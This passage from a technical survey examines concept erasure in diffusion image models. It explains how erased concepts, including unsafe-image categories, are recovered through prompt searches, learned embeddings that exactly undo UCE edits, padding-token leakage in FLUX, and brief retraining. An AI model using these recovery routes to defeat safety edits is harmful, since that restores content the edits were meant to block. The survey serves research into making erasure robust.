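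TICoE, which Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Text Prompts*, uses pictures differently, mainly to help the model tell the concept from its lookalikes. A language model writes many descriptions of the concept, and TICoE trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 on random mixtures of their embeddings so that the erasure covers the space between the descriptions. It also trains on about 200 pictures per concept, generated by the original model and supplied as noisy latents at three sizes. After the tench was erased, a classifier found the requested goldfish in 96.3 per cent of TICoE's pictures, compared with 59.6 per cent for UCE, 48.2 per cent for Co-Erasing and 98.2 per cent for the unedited model.

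All of TICoE's recovery tests use text prompts. On the object in its ablation, a search for prompts succeeded 2 per cent of the time against the full method, 16 per cent without the multi-scale pictures and 38 per cent without the mixtures of descriptions. The mixtures matter more, as one would expect in a text-based test. TICoE's training objective also always includes an embedding of the concept's description, so it trains the model's response to text that describes a church, but doesn't directly constrain the model when the church is introduced another way and the text is empty.

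Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, address that gap. For Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they took 100 pictures in his style and made ten realistic versions of each with the same scene and layout. Training adds noise to the Van Gogh picture and asks the denoiser for the noise prediction that would lead to the realistic version instead. With $z_{\text{src}}$ and $z_{\text{ref}}$ as the two clean latents, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ again as the amounts of picture and noise, the target is

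$$\epsilon_t^{*}=\frac{z_t-a_t\,z_{\text{ref}}}{b_t}=\epsilon+\frac{a_t}{b_t}\,(z_{\text{src}}-z_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the real noise plus a push from one picture toward the other. The model learns this target both with the picture's caption and with an empty prompt. Another term keeps its predictions on the realistic versions close to the original model's.

Training with the empty prompt made the most difference. When Xiang, Zhang and colleagues trained with captions only, their text-free inversion audit, TINA+, still recovered the style in 66 per cent of cases. It recovered the style in 2 per cent when they trained with the empty prompt only, and in none when they used both. TICoE has no empty-prompt objective of this kind, so it may well have the same weakness as caption-only training.

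They also varied which weights the training could change, keeping everything else the same.

| Trained part of the denoiser | Parameters | Van Gogh recovered by TINA+ | Van Gogh recovered by prompt search |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_k$ and $W_v$ of cross-attention | 19.2 million | 46% | 2% |
| All of cross-attention | 44.0 million | 2% | 0% |
| All of self-attention | 49.6 million | 0% | 6% |
| Both kinds of attention | 93.5 million | 0% | 0% |

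The first row covers the key and value matrices, which are the ones a closed-form edit changes. Training them on pictures, both with captions and with an empty prompt, lowered the recovery rate under TINA+ only to 46 per cent, from 76 per cent for the original model. This is probably because an empty prompt gives the same keys and values whatever the picture shows. Changing those two matrices gives the layer only a limited way to respond to Van Gogh's brushwork, whereas the query and output projections work on image features directly.

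The full method scored zero on all seven of its audits for Van Gogh. Six use prompts or learned embeddings, and the seventh is TINA+. None uses an adapter, a control network or an image-to-image starting point.

VisualErase would probably do well on image-to-image generation with an empty prompt, which closely resembles its training because both start from a noised Van Gogh picture. But it would do so by turning the painting into a realistic scene, whereas a model that had never seen a Van Gogh might simply follow the brushstrokes. A zero on that test would therefore be evidence of a learned redirection, not necessarily of missing knowledge.

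An adapter's effect is harder to predict because it adds its own term to every cross-attention layer, and VisualErase was trained without that term. The retrained self-attention might still turn emerging brushwork into something realistic, or the adapter might restore the brushwork at every step.

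## What changes in models that have no separate cross-attention layer?

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, both released in 2024, use a transformer as their denoiser instead of a U-Net. Both models use joint attention, so a closed-form edit has no cross-attention layer to change. Most erasure research on newer models uses one of the open versions of Black Forest Labs' FLUX, either FLUX.1-dev or the faster FLUX.1-schnell.

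### Text and image in one sequence

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the image features supply the queries and the text embeddings supply the keys and values. In joint attention, text and image each supply all three. An appendix to *Padding Tone* gives the attention weights for both designs:

$$A_{\text{cross}}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{img}}K_{\text{txt}}^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad A_{\text{joint}}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{txt}},Q_{\text{img}}]\,[K_{\text{txt}},K_{\text{img}}]^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

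The square brackets join two lists of tokens into one. Each row of $A$ belongs to a token that receives information, and each column to a token that supplies it. In joint attention, every token has both a row and a column. Image cells still receive information from the text and from one another, as they do in a U-Net. But text tokens also receive information from one another and from the image, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no path from the image to the text.

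Leaving out some details, the features $h_i$ of a text token change in each block to

$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_{j\in\text{text}}A_{ij}\,W_v^{\text{txt}}h_j+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}A_{ij}\,W_v^{\text{img}}\varphi_j ,$$

where $\varphi_j$ again stands for the features of an image cell. The result goes into the next block. At the next denoising step, the text starts again from the encoder's embeddings, but the picture is cleaner, so the text tokens change in a different way. The matrix $W_v^{\text{txt}}$ therefore receives different inputs in every block, at every step and for every starting latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, it receives the same 77 embeddings throughout.

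FLUX's dual-stream blocks have separate projection matrices for text and image, so an edit can change the text matrices alone. Its single-stream blocks use the same matrices for all tokens, so an edit there also changes how the model processes the image. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) describes Z-Erase, an erasure method for single-stream models that separates the effects of text and image tokens.

According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), applying Erased Stable Diffusion, UCE or MACE to such models removes concepts only partly, because neither kind of block has an explicit cross-attention layer. But these models still link words to image regions. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attention column for "soccer" in FLUX.1-dev still picks out the matching part of the picture.

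### Why the edit is exact only at the first block

Suppose an editor solves the usual least-squares problem for the text matrices of every block, redirecting the encoder's embedding $c$ for "puppy" to $c^{*}$ for "cat". At the first block this works as it does in Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the token arrives there as $c$ (apart from an initial projection to the transformer's width). Each block then adds something to the token, so it reaches a later block as $h=c+r$, where $r$ is everything the earlier blocks added. With one redirected embedding and a negligible penalty, the edited matrix gives

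$$Wh=W_{\text{old}}(c^{*}+r)+\frac{c^{T}r}{\lVert c\rVert^2}\,W_{\text{old}}(c^{*}-c).$$

If $r$ is zero, this is the old output for "cat". Otherwise, it is the old output for a mixture of the encoder's representation of "cat" and the additions that the model computed for "puppy".

As a made-up example, let $W_{\text{old}}$ be the identity matrix, "puppy" $(1,0,0)$ and "cat" $(0,1,0)$. Suppose the first block adds 1 to a puppy token's third number and subtracts 1 from a cat token's. The puppy token reaches the second block as $(1,0,1)$, and the edited matrix turns it into $(0,1,1)$. A cat token in the original model would give $(0,1,-1)$. The edit makes the first two numbers match the cat's, but the third is still the puppy's.

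Information about the puppy can get into $r$ even if the edit works perfectly in the earlier blocks. The edit changes what other tokens receive from the puppy token, but the token itself still contains $c$. After attention, each block passes the token through a feed-forward network, which the edit doesn't change. The puppy token also receives values from the image and from words such as "grass", whose embeddings already contain some information about the puppy. It isn't clear how large $r$ becomes in practice, but comparing the token's features block by block for "puppy" and "cat" prompts would be a simple way to find out.

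Two exact results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 don't carry over to joint attention. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a UCE edit is equivalent to putting one filter $M$ in front of the original model, so the embedding $M^{-1}c$ brings the puppy back. In joint attention, the text queries and the feed-forward networks also use the text tokens, but without passing them through $M$. The equivalence fails as soon as the text tokens start to change. An embedding near $M^{-1}c$ might still work, but this is no longer guaranteed.

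SPEED, the method of Li and colleagues, does not change the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates without a prompt. In joint attention, even the tokens of an empty prompt take up content from the image, so a constraint on the text encoder's output protects only the first block. This mixing could also help erasure. If a partly generated image of a puppy adds puppy features to the text tokens, and those features overlap with $c$, the edited matrices will redirect part of them. A cross-attention edit does not redirect features that are already in the image.

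An editor could instead solve the problem separately for each block, using the features that arrive there. *Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares erasure methods on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and one of its FLUX versions edits the text projections with features collected at each layer. But those features vary with the prompt, the starting latent and the denoising step, and editing one block changes the inputs to all later ones. The editor therefore has to work through the blocks in order with a large sample of features, and the solution holds only on average over that sample.

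### Padding tokens as storage

The padding tokens in FLUX contain almost no information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder, but Toker and colleagues found that they gain content during denoising. The researchers applied the replacement test they had used on the text encoder to the denoiser of FLUX.1-schnell. Before every attention block at every step, they kept the features at the text positions under study and replaced those at the other text positions with the features that clean padding has at that point. They then used CLIP to compare each resulting image with the prompt and with the image generated from the full prompt.

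| Positions kept | Similarity to the prompt | Similarity to the full-prompt picture |
|---|---|---|
| Words and padding | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Padding only | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| First fifth of the padding | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Second fifth of the padding | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| None (clean padding throughout) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

On both measures, the padding alone brought the picture about halfway from the one made with clean padding to the one made with the full prompt. Most of the prompt-related content was in the first fifth of the padding. The picture made from the words alone matched the prompt as well as the full-prompt picture did, but the two were somewhat different, so the padding adds something the words don't fully replace.

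Toker and colleagues suggest that the model uses padding positions as registers, a term from vision transformer research for extra tokens that store information. Attention stores information in these positions in one block, and image cells can use it in a later block. The attention maps fit this account. In Stable Diffusion XL, only the words and the end-of-sequence token have strong attention links to the main areas of the image, while in FLUX many padding tokens do too.

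The padding seems to store more about appearance than about subject. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding alone produced a cosy picture that didn't fit the prompt well. For a prompt about two dogs writing poetry, it kept some of the visual features but lost the poetry. These are only two examples, but they suggest that padding would leak a style such as Van Gogh's more readily than an object such as a puppy.

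An edit aimed at the concept's own tokens can therefore miss concept features that the padding picks up during denoising. This doesn't happen in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where padding embeddings are fixed before denoising begins. If the edit works at the first block, the padding receives cat features from the puppy token. In later blocks, it can still receive puppy features from $r$, from other words and from the picture, and image cells can then read those features without using the puppy token. Editing $W_k$ and $W_v$ still affects the padding, since all text positions share those matrices, but it redirects only the part of the stored content that overlaps with $c$.

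Methods that find the concept by its position in the prompt are probably more vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues argue that all existing erasure methods for FLUX rely on this, because they lower the attention that the concept's tokens receive. Lowering that attention doesn't directly affect attention to the padding tokens. A good test would be to run the experiment from *Padding Tone* on a FLUX model with Van Gogh's style erased, keeping only the padding tokens. No such result seems to have been published.

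### Edits carried over to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX

Values matter more than keys in both separate cross-attention and joint attention. When Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has separate cross-attention, editing only the keys lowered the CLIP score from 28.75 to 27.67. Editing only the values lowered it to 26.29, almost as far as editing both (26.24), and changed the styles of four other painters less. For FLUX, which uses joint attention, *Uni-AdaVD* shows an example in which swapping the values turned a cat into a dog and a dog into a cat, while swapping the keys changed little.

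SPEED edits only the value matrices for this reason. Li and colleagues report adapting it to Stable Diffusion 3, but they show only example pictures, in which the erased concept is gone and another one survives. They give no rates and don't explain how they handled the changing text tokens. They ran their recovery tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a prompt search with access to the weights recovered the erased concept in 75 per cent of cases against SPEED, and in 45 per cent after they added extra RECE-style rounds of editing.

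*TRACE* (Carter, 2025) starts with a closed-form edit to the keys and values, then trains small low-rank additions that act late in denoising. The edit uses the single-embedding solution without a penalty, and its target is the end-of-sequence token, which Carter takes to represent an empty concept. That assumption is doubtful for CLIP unless the token comes from an empty prompt, because CLIP's end-of-sequence embedding summarizes the whole prompt.

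Carter also gives a theorem that the edited model should draw what the original draws with a neutral word in the prompt, if the concept's keys and values equal the neutral word's in every layer. This requires the other tokens' embeddings to be the same in both prompts, but they differ because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. In FLUX, the theorem also requires the concept's token to stay the same from block to block. Carter reports that TRACE matched EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, on some of the prompts for one category of unsafe images in FLUX.1-dev. Carter gives no figures for this comparison and no recovery tests on FLUX, so the result adds little evidence.

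*GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts small trained networks, which on FLUX.1-schnell sit in the joint-attention modules. A gate estimates what share of the current features lies in directions associated with the concept, and strengthens the inserted network's effect when that share is high. The method can therefore respond to image features as they develop, which a fixed change to the text matrices can do only indirectly. But anyone with the model files can presumably remove the inserted networks and restore the original model.

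The clearest figures on how older erasure methods perform on FLUX come from a comparison that measured how often ordinary prompts produced images in an unsafe category.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8% | 31.6% | 30.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 24.3% | 19.8% | 22.9% |
| MACE | 13.2% | 11.7% | 15.5% |
| SPEED | 21.4% | 17.9% | 19.6% |
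| GRACE | 11.1% | 10.7% | 12.6% |

After SPEED, 65 per cent of the original rate remained on FLUX, against 49 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1. After MACE, 52 per cent remained on FLUX and 30 per cent on Stable Diffusion 2.1. All six methods in the full comparison, including the new one, left a larger share on FLUX than on either of the models with cross-attention. This fits the argument that edits transfer badly to joint attention, but the models also differ in size, training data and text encoder. Gong, Liang and colleagues describe how they adapted their own method to FLUX but not how they adapted the others, so poor adaptation could explain part of the gap.

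### Which audits researchers have repeated

The FLUX figures above come from ordinary prompts. Gong, Liang and colleagues also ran two recovery tests, but only on Stable Diffusion. For FLUX, the main evidence on recovery comes from prompt searches and further training.

Jiang and colleagues found that prompt-based audits designed for Stable Diffusion rarely brought erased concepts back in FLUX.1-dev. This is weak evidence of better erasure, because the audits depend on the text encoder, and FLUX uses the language model T5 alongside CLIP. One audit represents a concept as the average difference between the embeddings of prompts with and without it. Jiang and colleagues computed this vector from 50 pairs of prompts. The nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary were close synonyms of the concept, but the nearest in T5's were unrelated words such as "matter" and "leader". T5's embeddings are also much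 larger, with up to 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers compared with CLIP's 77 of 768, and a single search could take more than 20 minutes.

Further training was much more effective. Jiang and colleagues restored erased concepts in FLUX.1-dev by training 3.57 megabytes of added text parameters, a tiny fraction of the model. Tae and colleagues tested six erasure methods on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the original model to guide the further training. The table gives their rates for a category of unsafe images.

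| | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six methods, before further training | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| Average of six methods, after further training | 50.5% | 40.3% |
| MACE, before further training | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| MACE, after further training | 58.3% | 20.0% |

Erasure on FLUX seems no harder to undo by training than erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MACE's erasure was much easier to undo on FLUX. But the original model guides the training and can supply the concept again, so the results don't show how much of the concept the edited model had kept.

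Rates from different studies are a poor guide to which architecture is harder to erase concepts from, because they depend heavily on the set-up. The rate for MACE was 2.1 per cent on FLUX.1-dev in the test by Tae and colleagues and 15.5 per cent on FLUX.1-schnell in the test by Gong, Liang and colleagues. Even on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same prompt search against MACE succeeded in 67 per cent of cases when run by Li and colleagues and in 6.7 per cent when run by Tae and colleagues, who used a stricter rule for counting unsafe images.

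No one seems to have published learned-embedding, completion or adapter tests on erased versions of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. TINA+ succeeded on PixArt, but PixArt has separate cross-attention layers, so that result doesn't settle the question for joint attention. The table gives a rough estimate of what should carry over from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Finding on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Should it hold with joint attention? | Evidence on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX |
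|---|---|---|
| Positions other than the concept's own word carry the concept | Probably more so, since T5 has no causal mask and even "a photo of a" can carry the puppy | Padding experiment on an unedited FLUX.1-schnell |
| An embedding can undo a UCE edit exactly | No, though an approximate version may exist | Apparently none |
| Unedited image weights complete a half-finished concept | Probably, at least where text and image have separate matrices | Apparently none |
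| An inverted latent can hold a whole picture | Yes, because the argument concerns the sampler, not the attention layers | Apparently none on erased models |
| A picture can enter through an adapter with its own matrices | Probably, but the edited text tokens would then also read from the changed image | Apparently none |
| Further training restores the concept | Yes | Tests on FLUX.1-dev by Jiang and colleagues and by Tae and colleagues |

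## Was the concept removed or only suppressed?

After Unified Concept Editing (UCE), Stable Diffusion 1.4 almost never drew a French horn when the prompt named one, but it drew one as often as before the edit when given a learned embedding. Whether the edit removed the concept depends on the definition of removal, and researchers use several.

### Four standards of removal

The weakest standard covers only prompts that name the concept. *Erased or Dormant?* writes it as

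$$\operatorname{supp}\,p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\cap\,\mathcal X_{\text{target}}=\emptyset\quad\text{for every }c\in\mathcal C_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}\,p_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the set of pictures the model can produce for the prompt $c$, $\mathcal X_{\text{target}}$ is the set of pictures that show the concept, and $\mathcal C_{\text{target}}$ is the set of prompts the editor chose. Probably no diffusion model could meet this condition literally, not even one trained without any pictures of French horns. Under deterministic sampling, nearly every picture has some starting latent that produces it, so a random latent always has some chance, however small, of producing a picture that shows the concept. In practice, the standard has to be a low rate of such pictures rather than zero.

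Some methods aim only to disrupt the match between text and image. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) does this by making small changes to the text encoder. A stricter standard is that no text should produce the concept, including synonyms, descriptions, translations and odd strings found by search.

The definition of removal used so far is even stricter. It requires that the model be unable to produce the concept by any route that doesn't supply the concept. For example, a reference photo of a church supplies the church, but random noise doesn't.

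The remaining standard is that the edited model should behave like one trained from scratch without the concept. This is the usual ideal in machine unlearning, the field that tries to undo the effect of particular training data, and *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) defines perfect unlearning this way. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition that sounds similar but is much weaker. Its target is the set of images the original model generates, minus those that show the concept. If the concept were churches, a filter that discarded every picture of a church would meet that definition without changing the model.

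| Standard | Routes that test it | UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No output when the prompt names the concept | Plain prompts | Roughly met for most objects and people, not for styles |
| No output for any text | Synonyms, descriptions, other languages, searches over tokens | Not met |
| No output without outside information | Added noise, vectors computed from the weights, unprompted pictures, retraining on data that lack the concept | Not met, since a vector computed from the weights restores the concept |
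| Same behaviour as a model never trained on the concept | Any route, with such a model as the control | Unknown, because the control seems not to exist at full scale |

Learned embeddings, half-finished latents, inverted latents and reference images all supply some information about the concept. Results obtained with them therefore mean little without a comparison to a model that was never trained on the concept.

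The standards can't be ranked from weakest to strictest. A model that turned every church into a barn, whatever the input, would pass every test in the table except the comparison with a model never trained on churches. The never-trained model might itself fail the text test by drawing a passable church from "a stone building with a spire".

### What the model draws instead

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues distinguish between two mechanisms of erasure, guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. After destruction, the prompt still steers the model toward a church, but the model has become unlikely to generate church pictures. A sensible replacement picture isn't evidence for either mechanism, because a diffusion model also draws something sensible when the prompt is random letters.

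They also expected the replacements to differ. If the steering still works but the edit has made churches unlikely, the model should produce the nearest likely thing, and roughly the same thing each time. If the edit disabled the steering, the pictures should vary as unprompted pictures do. To test this, they strengthened each edit gradually, generated 25 pictures per concept, and measured how far the pictures' average CLIP embedding had moved from its position in the original model. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the edit's strength, and the pictures converged on one alternative. With the two variants of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the distance grew more slowly as the edit got stronger, and the replacements were more varied.

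This is suggestive, but the curves have a simpler explanation. ESD trains the model toward a fixed target computed from a frozen copy of the original, so the pictures should stop changing once the model reaches it. Gradient ascent maximizes the error on the concept, an objective that, as Yuan and colleagues point out, has no end point, and a task vector can be scaled up indefinitely. The shape of the curve may therefore reflect whether the method has an end point rather than whether the model has forgotten churches.

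The reported comparison covers these four methods but no closed-form edit, whose result can be derived algebraically. As the editor lowers the penalty $\lambda_2$, the output for "puppy" approaches the old output for "cat" and levels off there. That curve would suggest avoidance, but the replacements would all be cats, and that consistency would suggest destruction. If the editor had redirected "puppy" to the empty prompt, the replacements would vary, so their consistency depends on the target the editor picked. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues concede that avoidance can also produce consistent alternatives.

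Several methods don't fit either type. STEREO held up about as well as gradient ascent against plain prompts and added noise, and nearly as well against learned embeddings, but it did much worse on the completion test when the original model ran the first 10 steps. This may be because STEREO trains against prompts that bring the concept back, which would mostly block routes that begin with text. The task-vector method did well on the same completion test but still filled in a recognizable *Starry Night*. RECE resists searches over tokens much better than it resists learned embeddings. Even gradient ascent, the clearest case of destruction, sometimes left a model that drew the concept when the auditor added noise, in cases where both input searches had failed.

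So "avoidance" and "destruction" work better as descriptions of how a model responds along one route than as labels for a whole method.

### Teaching the concept again

Another way to look for a dormant concept is to train the edited model briefly and see whether the concept returns. *Erased or Dormant?* did this with copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which UCE or ESD had erased ten objects and five painters' styles. One retraining method was DreamBooth, which used a few example pictures of the concept. The other reversed ESD's objective, so the model learned to steer toward the concept. The table shows how often an image classifier found the objects.

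| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |

The objects clearly come back, but the table doesn't show where they come from. After DreamBooth, the UCE model drew chain saws 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.3 per cent for the original. For Caravaggio's style, the CLIP similarity was 0.233 in the original model, 0.085 after UCE and 0.884 after DreamBooth. Scores that far above the original's must come partly from the example pictures. The reversed ESD training avoids this problem by using no example pictures, but it needs noise predictions for the concept's name as a target. The notation suggests that these come from the original model, in which case the edited model is being trained to match the original.

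Each retraining run for the cassette player took less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The original model drew a cassette player in only 6.8 per cent of pictures, so there was little to restore.

In *LURE*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored several concepts at once in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They retrained the denoiser on three example pictures per concept, paired with the concept's ordinary name, and added a term that keeps predictions for different concepts from interfering with one another. During generation, they used a small classifier on the latent to accept a picture only if the intended concept was the most likely one. The table covers four objects that each method had erased together. Each pair of figures gives the share of pictures with the object before and after retraining.

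| Object | Original model | UCE | RECE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 95.2% | 0% → 92.0% | 0% → 79.8% | 0.6% → 95.8% |
| French horn | 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 99.0% | 1.2% → 100% |
| Golf ball | 95.2% | 0.2% → 100% | 0% → 85.8% | 42.2% → 99.8% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0% → 95.8% | 0% → 81.4% | 1.4% → 99.4% |

The final classifier raises these rates by discarding failures. In an ablation on English springers, parachutes and tenches, removing the classifier lowered the rate from 95.8 to 78.2 per cent for parachutes and from 69.6 to 36.2 per cent for tenches.

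Neither study shows that the models relearned faster than they would have learned something new. DreamBooth exists to teach models subjects they have never seen, and it does so in minutes, so quick success is what we'd expect with or without a memory of churches. A useful measure would be the saving

$$S=1-\frac{N_{\text{erased}}}{N_{\text{new}}},$$

where $N_{\text{erased}}$ is the number of training steps an edited model needs to reach some rate of churches, and $N_{\text{new}}$ is the number needed by a comparable model that never saw one. If $S$ is near zero, the edited model has no head start. Nobody seems to have measured it for a full-scale text-to-image model.

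One result from Sun and colleagues counts against the view that erasure leaves the knowledge intact and only breaks the link to it. When they trained on the example pictures for three concepts together, without their additions, English springers came back in only 9.6 per cent of pictures and tenches in 13.2 per cent. They attribute this to conflicts between the concepts during training, which is plausible, but the concepts still did not return easily.

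### Retraining without the concept

Training pictures can't teach a model a concept that none of them shows. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of seven methods, then trained the edited models on pictures of other celebrities, as an ordinary developer might do with a published model. In a separate task, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, and trained on other objects.

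| Method | Erased celebrities, before → after training | Erased objects, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% |

Models erased with ESD or EraseDiff (which trains the model to forget through a two-level optimization) can generate an erased person again after retraining on pictures of other people. For these two methods, this is the best evidence of suppression in the literature on retraining. Pictures of other people can't teach a model the erased person's face or which name goes with it, so the model must have kept both.

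Yuan and colleagues suggest why training on unrelated data undoes this kind of erasure. In their account, the erasing objective never converges, while a second objective keeps the weights close to their original values to preserve everything else the model can generate. The edited model ends up near the original but not at a stable point, so ordinary training lets it return toward the original.

UCE barely moves, and it would be easy to conclude that UCE removed the celebrities. The algebra suggests otherwise. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, training changes a matrix $W$ by a sum of products of error signals $g_i$ and the embeddings $x_i$ in the training captions, so the output for an erased embedding $c$ changes by

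$$\Delta W\,c=-\eta\sum_i g_i\,(x_i^{T}c).$$

If the captions' embeddings have little overlap with $c$, the output for $c$ stays where the edit put it. The error signals are probably small too, because UCE barely changes the model's response to ordinary captions. Neither effect depends on what the other 98 per cent of the denoiser can draw, so the model could still be able to draw every celebrity's face and pass the test. Yuan and colleagues class UCE as a filter on the text and leave it out of their analysis for that reason.

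Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture instead that UCE did better than MACE because UCE maps the name itself to something general, such as "a person", while the closed-form part of MACE only redirects the words around the name. They also found that, after UCE, the concept did not return when they trained small low-rank additions but returned slightly when they trained all the weights.

An edit that does better on the other tests can still be easier to undo by retraining. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ten stages, on pictures of subjects progressively further from the erased one. With ESD-u, the variant that leaves cross-attention alone, golf balls returned after training on only 50 pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned several stages later. With ESD-x, which changes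 only cross-attention, golf balls took longer to return and the style never did. Yet ESD-u had withstood learned embeddings and half-finished latents better than ESD-x. Aladawi and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same weights that ESD-u changed, so it reverses the edit directly.

Van Gogh's style did not return when the UCE-edited model was retrained. UCE never properly erased the golf ball, which appeared in 80 per cent of pictures before any retraining. Aladawi and colleagues attribute this failure to the settings and the format of the text embeddings. *Erased or Dormant?* reports 68.5 per cent for the same object after UCE, and Sun and colleagues report 0.2 per cent. These are different edited models, which matters when comparing results for "UCE" across papers.

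### Could the model rebuild a church from parts?

A sceptic could accept every recovery result and still say they show only that the model is good at combining parts, not that it kept the concept. A church, for example, is largely stone walls, a tower, tall windows and a cross, and a model that can draw each of these might put them together when an input leads it to.

The objection is strong for objects with a describable structure, and it probably applies to some of the objects in the table above. Automobiles came back after ESD, but that test did not erase trucks, and the unedited text encoder still places "automobile" close to "truck". A model could use its representation of trucks to generate a car, even if its representation of cars were gone.

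The explanation that a model rebuilds an erased concept from related ones is much weaker when the concept's details are arbitrary. A model can't derive Andrew Garfield's face from other people's features, or Snoopy in particular from black ears and a white dog. The fact that erased celebrities return after training on other celebrities is therefore better evidence of retained knowledge than the return of any church. Van Gogh's style is in between, because thick swirling brushstrokes are easy to describe but his particular way of using them is not.

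The objection also affects what an editor should aim for. If a model never trained on churches would draw a rough church from a good description, then requiring the edited model never to do so goes beyond making it forget churches. An editor could meet that requirement only by damaging the model's ability to draw the parts of a church, which also appear in other things.

The side effects of erasure give some evidence of how much concepts overlap. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, erased Pikachu from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then prompted it for a banana. The original model produced one in 80 per cent of pictures. The figure fell to 60 per cent after UCE, 40 after MACE, 20 after ESD and 10 after Receler. Some of MACE's bananas had the wrong colour, possibly because erasing Pikachu had also affected yellow. With only ten pictures per word, the exact percentages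 don't mean much, but the rate fell for every method in the comparison.

Aladawi and colleagues found a related effect when they tried to make erasure more durable. Their method trains the edited model a little further while blocking changes in directions that matter for a chosen set of other concepts. After ESD-u had erased the golf ball, using other sports balls as this set delayed the concept's return slightly, and using white, round things such as pearls and eggs delayed it about twice as long. The network seems to link concepts more by appearance than by category.

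### Reading the erased concept from the weights

Erasing a concept also leaves a trace in the weights, which a model that never learned the concept would not have. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that someone with both the original and the edited weights can often work out exactly which concepts the editor erased.

For a closed-form edit with one redirected embedding and no preserve set, it is easy to see why. The change to each matrix is

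$$\Delta W=W-W_{\text{old}}=\frac{W_{\text{old}}(c^{*}-c)\,c^{T}}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda_2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W^{T}\Delta W=k\,cc^{T}$$

for some positive number $k$. The only direction in $\Delta W^{T}\Delta W$ is the embedding of the erased word. An auditor subtracts one set of weights from the other, computes this product, and looks for the word in the dictionary whose embedding points the same way. With a preserve set the direction tilts, to $A^{-1}c$ in the notation of the original solution, and with several redirected embeddings there are several directions. Their number then gives a hint of how many concepts the editor chose.

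The method of Deng and colleagues, called TRACER, works without knowing the erasure method.

1. It finds every matrix that changed and computes $\Delta W^{T}\Delta W$ for each. This removes the output side, so that matrices of different widths can be added together if they read the same kind of input.
2. It places each word of a vocabulary in neutral phrases and records the representation that the changed matrices would receive. It then plays down the directions that all words have in common.
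3. It picks the word that accounts for the largest share of the total change, then the word that accounts for most of what remains, and so on.
4. It stops when the best remaining word no longer stands out from the rest.

Deng and colleagues count a success only if the list matches the erased set exactly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, every UCE model they tested met this standard, with 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 objects erased. So did every STEREO model with one or three objects erased, so a more thorough erasure doesn't hide the mark. For UCE edits to Stable Diffusion 3, the success rate was 100 per cent for one or three objects and 94 per cent for five. For two methods on FLUX.1, it was 100 per cent throughout.

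Comparing pictures from the two models worked far less well than TRACER. When UCE had erased five objects, the comparison found 36.6 per cent of the erased objects, given their number and a list of 1,000 candidate names. TRACER found all five in seconds without generating a picture.

The method needs the original weights, and the erased concept must be in the vocabulary. These tests used common objects, whose names are easier to list than those of private individuals. A successful identification shows what the editor changed but gives no evidence about what the model can still draw. Even so, if a developer erases a few people from a public model to protect their privacy and then publishes the result, comparing the two files may reveal who asked to be erased.

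### What deeper erasure costs

Erasure methods that resist more routes tend to do more harm to unrelated concepts. In tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, models edited with UCE drew unrelated concepts correctly in 75.0 per cent of pictures. The figure was 52.8 per cent for STEREO and 52.2 per cent for gradient ascent, both among the hardest methods to undo through the prompt.

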